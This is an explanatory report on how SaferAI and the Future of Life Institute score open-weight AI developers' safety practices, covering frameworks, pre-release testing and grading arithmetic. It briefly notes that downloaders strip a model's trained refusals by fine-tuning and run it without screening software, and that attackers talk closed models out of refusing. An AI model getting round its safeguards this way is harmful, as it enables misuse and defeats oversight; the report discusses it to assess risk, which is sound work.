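# Independent scorecards of open-weight AI developers' safety practices

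## What is being graded, and by whom

Since 2024, a few non-profit organisations have published safety scorecards that rate several AI companies against the same criteria. These cover which tests a company runs on a model before release, what it tells the public about those tests, and what it has promised to do if a test reveals something dangerous. The two best-known scorecards are the risk-management ratings from SaferAI, a research and governance non-profit, and the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Both have graded companies that let anyone download their models as well as companies that keep their models on their own servers.

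### What publishing the weights changes

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets during training. A company can keep that file private and sell access through a website or a programming interface (API), as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their leading models, or it can post the file online. Users can download an "open-weight" model and run it on their own hardware, as Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* explains. Many Chinese models are open-weight, while the top American ones tend to be closed. Meta, the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Alibaba, and the French company Mistral have all released important open-weight models.

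A developer cannot recall model weights that other people have copied. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's closed model Fable 5 within days of its release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The order could take effect because Anthropic controlled the servers that held the weights. If the weights had been public, the order could have stopped new downloads from the official page but done little about existing copies.

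The safeguards are also easier to remove. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests and run separate software that screens its inputs and outputs and monitors for abuse. Someone who downloads the model can run it without that software. The trained refusals are part of the weights, but a user can often remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples the user chooses.

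*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that an unchanged model can also become more dangerous over time after release, because outsiders build better tools around it or find new ways to attack it. The developer of a closed model can respond by adding protections, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a safer successor and hope that people switch. Tests before release therefore matter more for open-weight models, because they are the developer's last chance to act on a bad result.

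A company can pause between offering a model and releasing its weights, as Mistral did with its most recent large model. In October 2026 it offered Mistral Large 4 first through an API, with the weights to follow once security tests were complete, according to ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*. Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reported that the model was available to download by 29 October. During those three weeks, Mistral could still have decided to withhold the weights.

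Mistral also argues that releasing weights helps people who defend software. They often have to prove that a flaw is real, the company says, and closed models tend to refuse that work, while attackers talk the same models out of refusing. This is a serious argument about whether to publish weights, but it does not weaken the case for testing them first. The value to defenders and the danger from attackers both depend on what the model can do, which developers find out by testing.

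### Four things that testers do

**Dangerous-capability evaluations** measure whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example through a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Testers give the model questions or tasks and often compare its answers with experts' answers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI, gives Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an example. Anthropic scored the model on LAB-Bench, a public biology benchmark, and measured how much of the work of acquiring a pathogen it could automate.

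**Elicitation** is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. A low score can mean that the model lacks the skill or that the testers failed to draw it out. Mistral reported that Large 4 solved 93% of the exercises in Cybench, a set of hacking problems, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused parts of the task, so their scores are almost no evidence of their skill. One remedy is to test a version without the safeguards. OpenAI did this with deep research, its research agent, and judged such versions to be "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. For an open-weight model, good elicitation would also include fine-tuning the model to remove its refusals, because some of the people who download it will do the same.

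**External testing** is done by people outside the company. Cybernews reported that Mistral said it planned to give cybersecurity experts and government authorities a version of Large 4 with fewer safety restrictions before releasing the weights. The value of such testing depends on how much time and access the testers have, whether they can publish what they find, and who they are. In its 2026 survey of companies, the Future of Life Institute asked about financial, governance and commercial ties between each developer and its outside evaluators.

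**Human uplift trials** compare how well people do a risky task with and without the model. They come closest to measuring whether the model makes a person more dangerous, but they cost more than benchmarks because they need participants. Anthropic ran such trials with novices for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The result of an uplift trial depends heavily on what the comparison group may use. OpenAI's safety policy sets the baseline at the tools available in 2021. Meta's standard is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. The more capable the models already in circulation, the less any new one adds, so on that reading each open-weight release makes the next easier to justify. Stelling and colleagues raise a related worry, that measuring risk relative to competitors could lower standards across the whole industry.

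### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which severe risks it will test for and how it will respond to the results. Most frameworks have an if-then structure, in which the company names a dangerous capability, tests for it, and commits to certain protections, or to stopping, if the model has it. Meta's framework, for instance, states that the company will stop development if a model reaches its "critical" risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk.

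By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published frameworks and compared them on nine elements, including capability thresholds, security for the weights, conditions for halting deployment, and a commitment to full elicitation. Only six frameworks contained all nine elements. They came from Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi company. METR checked only whether each element was present, so a framework could contain all nine in vague form.

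Much of the pressure to publish came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to voluntary pledges. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which commits signatories to assess risks before deployment, to set thresholds at which risks become intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep risks below those thresholds. Before the next summit, in France, each company was to publish a safety framework showing how it had done so.

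Signatories may withhold information that would increase risk, or that is commercially sensitive to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. The pledges cover only "frontier" models, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced, so a company some way behind the leaders could argue that its models are exempt. The pledge to secure weights refers to "unreleased" weights, which leaves unclear what a developer must do once it has published them.

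Meta, Mistral and Zhipu were among the original sixteen, and Zhipu was then the only Chinese company on the list. Four more joined in February 2025, days before the Paris summit: Nvidia, Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. Alibaba did not, although the news service MLex (2025) noted that it had money in both MiniMax and Zhipu. The position of the five open-weight developers, as the Future of Life Institute recorded it in mid-2026, was this:

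| Developer | Signed the Seoul commitments | Published a safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral | Yes | No |
| Zhipu | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No |
| Alibaba | No | No |

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the table would not include any framework the four published later. In its July report, the institute still urged all four to publish one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, also names Mistral and Zhipu as signatories that have not published a framework, along with MiniMax, 01.AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

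A developer may have a framework without publishing it. Mistral has signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers of the riskiest models to submit a framework to the EU's AI Office. It may therefore have to give regulators a document that the public has not seen. Meta published a framework but declined to sign the Code. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed a voluntary pledge in Seoul, but they and other Chinese developers are subject to binding national rules on AI.

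### The scorecards

The main editions so far are:

- **October 2024:** SaferAI's first ratings.
- **December 2024:** the first AI Safety Index, covering six companies. (The Future of Life Institute's own list of editions gives November.)
- **July 2025:** new SaferAI ratings, and the second Index.
- **December 2025:** the third Index.
- **July 2026:** the fourth Index, and the latest update to SaferAI's ratings.

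The Index added the open-weight developers gradually. *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) reports that the second edition covered seven companies, including Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu. Alibaba had joined by the third edition, which Cumming (2025) announced, and Mistral joined in the fourth. SaferAI's coverage of these developers has narrowed, because its recent work scores the text of published frameworks and Meta is the only one of the five that has published one.

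The Index also takes its indicators for safety frameworks, and the evidence behind them, from SaferAI, though a separate panel of experts recruited by the Future of Life Institute does the grading. Agreement between the two scorecards on safety frameworks is therefore weaker confirmation than if they had worked independently. The institute is not a neutral observer of AI policy either. One of its 2026 indicators records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 open letter calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

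### Why outsiders grade at all

AI companies mostly decide which tests to run and which results to publish, whereas in many industries a regulator would inspect the tests. Company pledges to allow outside testing have a mixed record. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024.

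Law has begun to fill the gap. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. Meanwhile, the Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

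The graders hope to put more pressure on developers to improve safety. The Future of Life Institute says that competition may reward profit over safety, and that a public comparison gives companies a reputational reason to do better. Stelling and colleagues add that when one company commits to a measure, its rivals find it harder to call that measure impractical. They also expect regulators, investors and businesses that build on these models to use the results. It is hard to say how much of this happens. Companies sometimes change course after a bad rating, but one may matter less to a developer that gives its model away to users around the world than to a company selling to cautious corporate customers.

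Graders work largely from what companies choose to reveal. The Future of Life Institute sends companies a questionnaire to fill the gaps, but of the five open-weight developers, only Meta and Zhipu answered the 2026 version. The institute acknowledges it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also says it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice. A developer that tested its model carefully but published nothing would look much like one that had not tested at all.

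## SaferAI's ratings: from all public documents to written policies only

SaferAI has used two methods to rate AI companies. In October 2024 its researchers read everything a company had published about managing risk, including system cards and research papers. In 2025 they read only the company's safety framework. The newer method is easier to apply consistently, but it leaves four of the five open-weight developers without a rating and gives a company no credit for the tests it has run.

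### The October 2024 ratings

SaferAI's first ratings covered Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI, on a scale from 0 to 5. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.2, which SaferAI labelled "moderate" (Chow, 2024, *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*). SaferAI rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak" and Meta and Mistral "very weak", and gave xAI 0. Chow gives figures only for Anthropic and xAI, so it is unclear whether Meta or Mistral scored higher.

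SaferAI looked at how each company red-teamed its models (had people attack them to find flaws), modelled threats (worked out how someone could use a model to cause harm) and reduced the risks. SaferAI's researchers did not attack any models themselves, and TIME corrected the first version of Chow's article on this point.

*Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI's own account of the method, defines 0 as non-existent risk management and 5 as strong risk management. It groups the criteria into three dimensions:

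- Risk identification covers how a company finds possible harms and models how they could come about.
- Risk tolerance and analysis covers how much risk the company will accept, and how it would notice that a model had exceeded that level.
- Risk mitigation covers its plans for reducing risk and its evidence that they are sufficient.

SaferAI considers risk tolerance the most important part. It wants each company to state how much risk it finds acceptable as a number that combines the probability of a harm with its severity. SaferAI argues that companies already make this choice, whether or not they realise it. Suppose two people disagree about whether the safeguards on a capable model are good enough. One fears a scenario that could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance at about 5% and would accept it, because holding back also has risks. Better tests might narrow their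 disagreement about the odds, but could not show whether 5% is acceptable. None of the companies had published such a number, and they fell furthest short on risk tolerance.

SaferAI left internal governance out of the first ratings. Good governance improves a company's performance on everything else, so scoring it separately might count the same strength twice. SaferAI said it would return to the problem, and in 2025 it made governance a quarter of the grade.

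Even the broader method depended heavily on disclosure. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, told Chow that xAI received the lowest possible score because it had published almost nothing about risk management. He hoped it would publish something within six months so that SaferAI could raise the grade. xAI published a first version of its framework in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, which was the deadline companies had accepted in Seoul. The rating may have helped, though the deadline is enough to explain the timing.

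A commenter on SaferAI's post argued that, by focusing on the leading developers, SaferAI had overlooked the open-source community, which could reproduce the same dangers a few years later even if every large company behaved responsibly. On this view, much of the risk from a company like Meta comes from how much it helps that community advance. Neither of SaferAI's methods measures this, because both assess how a company manages its own models.

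### How the 2025 ratings work

SaferAI published the new ratings in July 2025. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that even Anthropic, which presents itself as safety-minded, was far from strong risk management. SaferAI later wrote up the full method and revised some scores. The figures below come from that write-up unless otherwise noted.

The ratings cover the twelve companies that had published a framework, the same twelve that METR counted. SaferAI's researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

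- Risk identification asks whether a company classifies the known risks, searches for unknown ones, and models how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation asks whether it sets a risk tolerance and turns that into thresholds, both for what a model may be able to do and for how well the safeguards must work.
- Risk treatment covers security for the weights, safeguards against misuse, protection against loss of control, and continued monitoring.
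- Risk governance asks who makes decisions, who can challenge them, who audits the process, and what the company tells outsiders.

Each criterion has a checklist. One checklist, for example, includes whether the framework sets out the maximum harm the company will accept in each area of risk, even if only by describing a scenario. The scorer awards 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, where 0 means the framework does not mention the subject and 100% means it could hardly be better. The steps are smaller at the ends because SaferAI thinks it matters more to separate no mention from a passing one than to make fine distinctions in the middle.

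A company scores lower for writing "we may consider" a measure than for writing "we will". SaferAI reasons that a framework should settle what a company will do before a risk appears, so that staff, regulators and the public can check its behaviour against the text. On some criteria, a company can also earn marks by letting outsiders verify what it does, even if its public promises are loose.

Criteria within a dimension have different weights. In risk identification, known risks count for 40%, unknown risks for 20% and risk modelling for 40%. Meta scored 17.5% on known risks because it covered few of them and said little about why it excluded the rest. It scored 0% on unknown risks and 41% on risk modelling, the highest of any company. Its weighted total is 0.4 × 17.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 41, or about 23%.

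One researcher initially scored three of the dimensions, and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed every score for consistency across companies, and the team revised the scores until little disagreement remained. The team read more than 100 pages of frameworks and published over 100,000 words of reasoning, with quotations, so readers can look up the reasons for each score.

SaferAI's 2025 scores are hard to compare with its 2024 scores. Anthropic's score fell from 2.2 out of 5, or 44%, to 35% in July 2025, and Google DeepMind's also fell. But SaferAI had changed the scale, added a dimension and stopped reading most of the evidence, so the lower scores do not show that either company had become less careful.

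### Why SaferAI stopped reading system cards

One of SaferAI's three reasons for scoring only frameworks is that a framework commits a company to continuing practices, whereas a system card or research paper may record something the company did only once. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in 2022, but if its current framework does not mention the practice, SaferAI cannot tell whether Anthropic still does it.

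SaferAI also wanted a fairer comparison, since large companies publish far more than small ones and could score higher for that reason alone. It found system cards hard to score consistently because their depth varies so much, even between models from the same company. SaferAI says the change narrowed the ratings' scope but made them more rigorous.

These are good reasons if the aim is to compare commitments, but weaker ones if it is to learn which developers test their models. For an open-weight model, the tests before release matter most, so it matters less that a system card records a single occasion. The unevenness of system cards is also informative. If a company reports detailed biological tests for one model and none for the next, a scorecard of safety practices should reflect that.

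Testing carries little weight in the 2025 total. It is graded under the monitoring half of risk treatment, which makes up one eighth of the overall grade and also covers checking safeguards, publishing results and watching for new risks. On all of these criteria, companies are graded on what they say they will do. OpenAI earned 90% for describing its elicitation methods, while five companies earned 0 because nothing in their frameworks indicated that they would try to match the effort of a real attacker. No company scored above 25% for letting outsiders help design or vet its evaluations, and all twelve scored 0 on promising that outside evaluators could write up their findings without interference.

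### Developers without a framework

In 2024 SaferAI called Mistral's risk management "very weak". Under the new rule, SaferAI did not rate Mistral in 2025, because the company had not published the framework it promised in Seoul. Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the first six companies rated, and the same rule now excludes them.

This gives companies an odd incentive not to publish a framework. Cohere published a thin one and came last, with 8%. Mistral published none and does not appear in the table, though SaferAI names it in a note with the other Seoul signatories that have no framework. xAI scored zero in 2024 because it had published almost nothing, but under the 2025 rule it would not have been scored.

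A company without a framework could reasonably receive 0% on all 65 criteria, because SaferAI's scale gives 0% when a framework does not mention a subject. SaferAI could reply that it rates documents and that such a company has none to rate, but a score of 0% would fairly describe the company's public commitments, whatever it does in private. Leaving these companies out also makes the industry as a whole look better. The median score of the twelve rated companies is 18%, but it would have been 13.5% if SaferAI had counted as zeros the six signatories that it names as having no framework.

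### How Meta passed Google DeepMind

In 2024 SaferAI placed Google DeepMind a grade above Meta. In the 2025 ratings Meta came out one point ahead:

| Dimension | Meta | Google DeepMind | G42 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Median of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 23% | 22% | 17% | 32% | 26% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 27% | 21% | 18% | 28% | 21% | 17% |
| Risk treatment | 20% | 27% | 24% | 38% | 41% | 21% |
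| Risk governance | 15% | 11% | 38% | 35% | 49% | 20% |
| Overall score | 21% | 20% | 24% | 33% | 34% | 18% |

Meta earned its best marks for describing the outcomes it wants to prevent. It lists catastrophic outcomes for each area of risk and describes scenarios that could lead to them, such as a model carrying out a complete attack on a well-defended corporate network without human help. SaferAI gave Meta 75% for this description of its risk tolerance. It gave Google DeepMind 10% because Google refers to "severe harm" without defining it.

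Meta is much vaguer about what it would do. It scored 10% for security measures and 10% for safeguard thresholds, because it promises to reduce risk to "moderate" levels without explaining what counts as moderate. It commits to stress-testing its safeguards, but SaferAI notes that this applies only to models Meta is not considering for external release. The commitment therefore excludes the models the public can download.

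The overall scores are averages of the four dimensions. Meta's 23, 27, 20 and 15 give 21.25%, and Google DeepMind's 22, 21, 27 and 11 give 20.25%. Without risk governance, both companies average 23.3%, because Google's seven-point lead on risk treatment offsets Meta's leads on identification and analysis. Meta's overall lead therefore comes from governance, where it scored 15% and Google scored 11%, both below the median.

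SaferAI lowered Google's governance mark partly because Google's framework stopped naming the councils that oversee safety decisions. An earlier version named three internal councils, and the next version replaced their names with "appropriate governance function". The new wording does not show whether the councils stopped meeting or lost any authority.

SaferAI explains Meta's lead differently. It credits Meta with more explicit risk modelling and more detailed promises about monitoring after release, and it criticises Google for discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Meta did score higher on risk modelling, by 41% to 13%, but Google scored higher on covering known risks, by 43% to 18%, which left the two almost level on risk identification. The phrase SaferAI criticises comes from a passage that earned Google 75% for monitoring its safeguards, the highest mark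 of any company, compared with Meta's 50%.

Meta's one-point lead over Google is also small given how much judgement goes into the scores. The criterion on publishing risk models counts for 4% of the total, and SaferAI gave Meta 50% on it and Google 25%. Raising Google to 50% would add one point to its overall score and produce a tie, and SaferAI concedes that the boundary between 25% and 50% is not always sharp. The order also depends on the weights. Google would be narrowly ahead if risk treatment counted for 35% of the total and the other dimensions shared the rest equally.

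SaferAI's more detailed table of criteria, whose totals are closer to those of July 2025, has different scores for risk analysis, 30% for Meta and 18% for Google. With those scores, Meta leads by 24.3% to 22.3% even without governance. Meta is ahead in both versions but for different reasons, so it would be safer to treat the two frameworks as roughly equal. AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index, which cover more than frameworks, both rank Google higher.

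### G42 and the peer ceiling

G42 finished third with 24%, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. SaferAI discloses that it contributed to the process of writing G42's framework. Grading that framework was therefore a conflict of interest, even if every mark is honest. SaferAI's advice would also tend to steer the framework towards what it believes a framework should contain, which is what its criteria reward.

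SaferAI's published reasoning reduces this problem. G42 received 90% for setting up a management committee on frontier AI risk and 90% for committing to annual external audits, and anyone can check that the framework contains both provisions. G42 also scored well below Anthropic and OpenAI. But SaferAI does not specify which parts of the framework it worked on, so outsiders cannot tell how much of G42's score reflects the company's own initiative.

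G42's framework also affects SaferAI's "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best mark that any of the twelve companies achieved on each criterion. SaferAI puts the ceiling at 51%, nearly three times the median, and concludes that much stronger commitments are feasible because companies have already made them. beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?* quotes an earlier version of the ratings site that gave 53%.

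The ceiling for governance is 75%, partly because of G42's score for a management risk committee, on which no other company scored above 25%. If SaferAI suggested that committee, the ceiling partly reflects how far G42 was willing to follow SaferAI's advice. That would still show that such a commitment is possible, but it would be weaker evidence that the industry had arrived at it independently.

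The ceiling is also hard to interpret, because on 24 of the 65 criteria the best mark went to a company outside the five that SaferAI regards as the leading developers. SaferAI suggests that the leaders could learn from these companies, but also that companies further from the frontier may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to keep them. Readers cannot tell from the ratings which explanation applies.

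### Promises, practice and quality

SaferAI acknowledges that what a company writes may differ from what it does. Its scores would be too low for a careful company that documents little and too high for one that ignores its detailed promises. xAI, for example, committed to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a system card. SaferAI responds that it chose practices that companies ought to document publicly. Detailed commitments may expose a company to legal liability, but SaferAI considers that exposure part of the accountability a framework is meant to provide. A low score therefore means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management.

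This is a reasonable defence of the ratings as a measure of public commitments, but it does not help someone who wants to know whether a particular model is dangerous. SaferAI accepts that outsiders would need independent audits to learn which companies keep their promises, and hopes that laws such as California's SB 53 will bring companies' practice closer to their written policies.

The ratings also check whether a company has a process, but not how good it is. A company can earn marks for setting a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model in time, or for promising an outside audit even if it then hires an auditor without the necessary expertise or independence. SaferAI says that detecting such weaknesses would require internal documents and data on whether the safeguards work. Its scoring scale is a little misleading because the 90% mark is for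 implementation that "appears complete, robust, and mature", but the scorers have only the company's description of what it implements or plans to implement.

The low scores partly reflect the standard SaferAI chose. It took its criteria from industries with decades of risk management experience, and it calls them aspirational. The peer ceiling on risk analysis is only 28%, and SaferAI suggests that some of the methods it asks for may not exist yet. No company scored above 0 for expressing its risk tolerance fully in numbers. Such criteria show what is missing but do little to distinguish companies.

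SaferAI also accepts that flexible language can be sensible. If a framework is mainly for learning how to manage a new kind of risk, a company may need room to change its mind, and firm promises made too early could be wrong. Marking down "may" and "as appropriate" makes more sense if the framework is meant to let outsiders hold the company to account. SaferAI scores frameworks as accountability tools and finds that current ones are better suited to learning.

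The scores are for the 2025 policies and predate SaferAI's July 2026 update to its site. Anthropic's 34% is for its May 2025 version, which it replaced in February 2026 with one that dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. SaferAI's write-up does not score the new version. By June 2026 Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI had also published or updated fuller frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute found that the new texts still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority, all gaps that SaferAI had marked down a year earlier.

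## The AI Safety Index: an expert panel grading six domains

The Future of Life Institute can grade Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, which SaferAI leaves out, because its AI Safety Index draws on much more than written policies. Its staff collect test results, benchmark scores, news of lawsuits, whistleblowing rules and lobbying records, and a panel of outside experts uses them to assign letter grades. The Index is broader than SaferAI's ratings but harder to check. Readers can see the evidence and the averaged grades, but not how each reviewer reached their grades.

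### How the panel arrives at a grade

The Future of Life Institute groups its indicators into six domains. The July 2026 edition had 37 indicators:

- **Risk Assessment** (6 indicators) covers the tests a company has run on its current flagship model: dangerous-capability evaluations, elicitation, human uplift trials, external testing, independent review of the company's own evaluations, and bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws.
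- **Current Harms** (9) covers the model's scores on public safety benchmarks, along with privacy, labelling of AI-generated content, resistance to fine-tuning, safety incidents and military use.
- **Safety Frameworks** (4) covers the company's published framework, under SaferAI's four headings.
- **Existential Safety** (4) covers plans and research for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities.
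- **Governance and Accountability** (4) covers the company's legal structure and whether its staff can safely raise concerns.
- **Information Sharing** (10) covers what the company discloses about its models, which voluntary schemes it has joined, how it reports incidents, and what it says to the public and to lawmakers.

For Risk Assessment, the institute asks reviewers to look at "implemented assessments, not stated commitments". SaferAI stopped scoring implemented assessments in 2025.

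To choose which companies to grade, the Future of Life Institute starts with the quality of their models. For the December 2025 edition, it took the companies in the top ten of LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. It also kept Meta for one more edition because the company was still investing heavily, although it no longer had a frontier model. In July 2026 it kept DeepSeek for the same reason. It also required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, which probably explains why Mistral joined. At least two of the five open-weight developers have therefore been included as exceptions at some point. The index does not include open-weight developers further from the frontier, such as MiniMax.

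Future of Life Institute staff collect evidence from system cards, research papers, company policies, executives' interviews and testimony, and press reports. They prefer a company's own documents but use investigative journalism for practices the company has not disclosed. They also email each company a survey. Of the 35 questions in the 2026 survey, 16 concerned whistleblowing and 6 external testing before release. Zhipu has answered all three surveys since the July 2025 edition, and Meta answered for the first time in 2026. The panel judges the other three on public material alone.

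For each indicator, staff write a grading sheet explaining what the indicator covers, why it matters and what they found about each company. Since December 2025 the sheets have also summarised Chinese AI rules, so that reviewers don't have to judge Chinese companies by American norms of self-regulation. The 2026 sheets also summarise the EU's Code of Practice and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. The institute presents these rules as background, and reviewers decide how to weigh them.

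Each reviewer grades the domains that match their expertise, giving every company one letter per domain, from A+ to F. The standard is absolute, so in principle every company could get the same grade. Reviewers do not grade the indicators separately, and the institute does not tell them how much weight to give each one. For the December 2025 edition, they had ten days to grade, and each domain needed grades from at least three reviewers.

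**Averaging.** Staff convert each letter to a number on the American grade-point scale, where A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, D is 1.0, D- is 0.7 and F is 0. They average the reviewers' grades to get a domain score, then average the six domain scores with equal weight to get the overall score. DeepSeek's scores in December 2025 were:

(1.00 + 1.67 + 0.55 + 0.00 + 1.14 + 1.74) ÷ 6 = 1.02

The order is the one in the list above, so the 1.00 is for Risk Assessment and the 1.74 is for Information Sharing.

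The institute then converts the score back into a letter. Its published scores show that it rounds down, so a company gets a letter only if its score reaches that letter's value. DeepSeek's 1.02 was a D, while its 0.55 for Safety Frameworks was an F, because a D- starts at 0.7. Rounding down can make small changes look large. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in December 2025 to 2.28 in July 2026, which took it below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The summary table in the 2026 report and Axios both give OpenAI a C, although the report lists it as a C+ in one sentence elsewhere.

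### The grades so far

The table shows the overall grade and score of each open-weight developer in every edition.

| Developer | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Zhipu | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| DeepSeek | Not rated | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Alibaba | Not rated | Not rated | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
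| Mistral | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | F (0.33) |

The institute describes the Index as biannual, but it does not seem to have published a winter edition in 2026. The third edition came out on 2 December 2025, when Cumming (2025) announced it for the institute in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. On 2 December 2026, the Future of Life Institute's home page still listed the Summer 2026 edition among its recent projects and showed no later edition.

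No company has scored above a C+, and none of these five has scored above a D+. Anthropic has led the last three editions with nearly identical scores (2.64, 2.67 and 2.66). The open-weight developers' scores have changed much more. Of the eight companies the panel graded in both December 2025 and July 2026, only Meta improved.

The order within the lower group is not very reliable. If three reviewers grade a domain and one raises a grade from a D to a C, the domain score rises by 0.33 and the overall score by about 0.06. In December 2025, that was more than the gap between Zhipu and Meta (0.02) or between DeepSeek and Alibaba (0.04). In July 2026, only 0.01 separated Zhipu from Alibaba, so one reviewer could easily have reversed them. The scores are still precise enough to place Meta above Mistral.

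### How much pre-release testing counts

Nearly all the credit for pre-release testing comes from Risk Assessment, one of the six domains. If a company's grade in that domain rises from an F, counted as 0, to a C+, its domain score rises by 2.3 and its overall score by 2.3 ÷ 6, or about 0.38.

DeepSeek scored 0.47 overall in July 2026, with an F for Risk Assessment. The highest grade in that domain was a C+, which went to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If DeepSeek had also received a C+ there, with its other grades unchanged, its overall score would have been about 0.85, a D-. That would have moved it from eighth place to seventh, just behind Alibaba and Zhipu.

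Even this may overstate the gain slightly, because an F can stand for any score below 0.7. The institute did not publish numerical domain scores in July 2026, but DeepSeek's overall score implies that its six domain scores added up to about 2.8. Its two D- grades account for between 1.4 and 2.0 of that, so its four F grades must account for the rest. If DeepSeek already had nearly 0.7 for Risk Assessment, a C+ there would have raised its overall score by only about 0.27, to 0.74, which would still be a D- and seventh place.

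An A+ for testing would have raised the score by at most 0.72, to 1.19, which is a D. A company could run excellent pre-release tests, publish them in full, and still get a D if it did nothing else.

Testing also counts a little in other domains. Published research on dangerous-capability evaluations can help a company's Existential Safety grade, and promises about future testing can help its Safety Frameworks grade. But four of the six domains are mostly about policies, plans, company structure and communication. The overall grade, an equal-weight average, suits a reader who wants to know how responsible a company is overall, but the Risk Assessment grade is more useful for deciding how worried to be about a particular set of downloadable weights.

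Existential Safety has the same weight, and all five open-weight developers got an F for it in July 2026. That grade lowered all their scores and explains little of the difference between them.

### Why the editions are hard to compare

The institute has changed the indicators, the reviewers and the models, although it says it keeps its indicators largely stable so that readers can follow each company over time.

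The Future of Life Institute used 33 indicators in July 2025 and 35 in December 2025. For December it dropped two tests of how well models resist attack, one from the UK's AI Security Institute and one from the technology company Cisco, because nobody could repeat them on newer models. It replaced them with a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. It also added three indicators to Information Sharing, which record whether a company has signed the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments and an October 2025 statement on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In July 2026 it added safety incidents and military use to Current Harms, bringing the total to 37.

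The Future of Life Institute counted lobbying under Governance and Accountability in July 2025 but moved it to Information Sharing from December 2025, which did not affect the total. Information Sharing also grew from six indicators to ten. Meta's governance grade then rose from D- to D, while its Information Sharing grade fell from D to D-. Some of this probably reflects the move rather than any change at Meta, because the institute attributed Meta's low Information Sharing score partly to its lobbying against AI laws.

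The panel has also changed, from seven members in 2024 to six in July 2025, eight in December 2025 and seven in July 2026. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell have served on all four panels. Yoshua Bengio left after the first edition because of other commitments. With perhaps three to six people grading each domain, one arrival or departure can shift the average.

Risk Assessment is the best place to look for the effect of these changes, because its six indicators have stayed essentially the same since July 2025. The grades have still swung widely:

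| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | D (1.00) | D (1.18) | D+ |
| Zhipu | F (0.35) | D+ (1.50) | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.00) | D (1.00) | F |
| Alibaba | Not rated | D (1.00) | F |
| Mistral | Not rated | Not rated | F |

Since the indicators did not change, the swings in grades must come from changes in the evidence, the reviewers or how strictly they graded. All three Chinese developers fell back to an F in the same edition, which makes it less likely that each of them independently got worse. Anthropic and OpenAI also dropped in this domain, from a B to a C+. The reviewers may have expected more from companies as models became more powerful, in which case a company's grade could fall even if its practices stayed the same.

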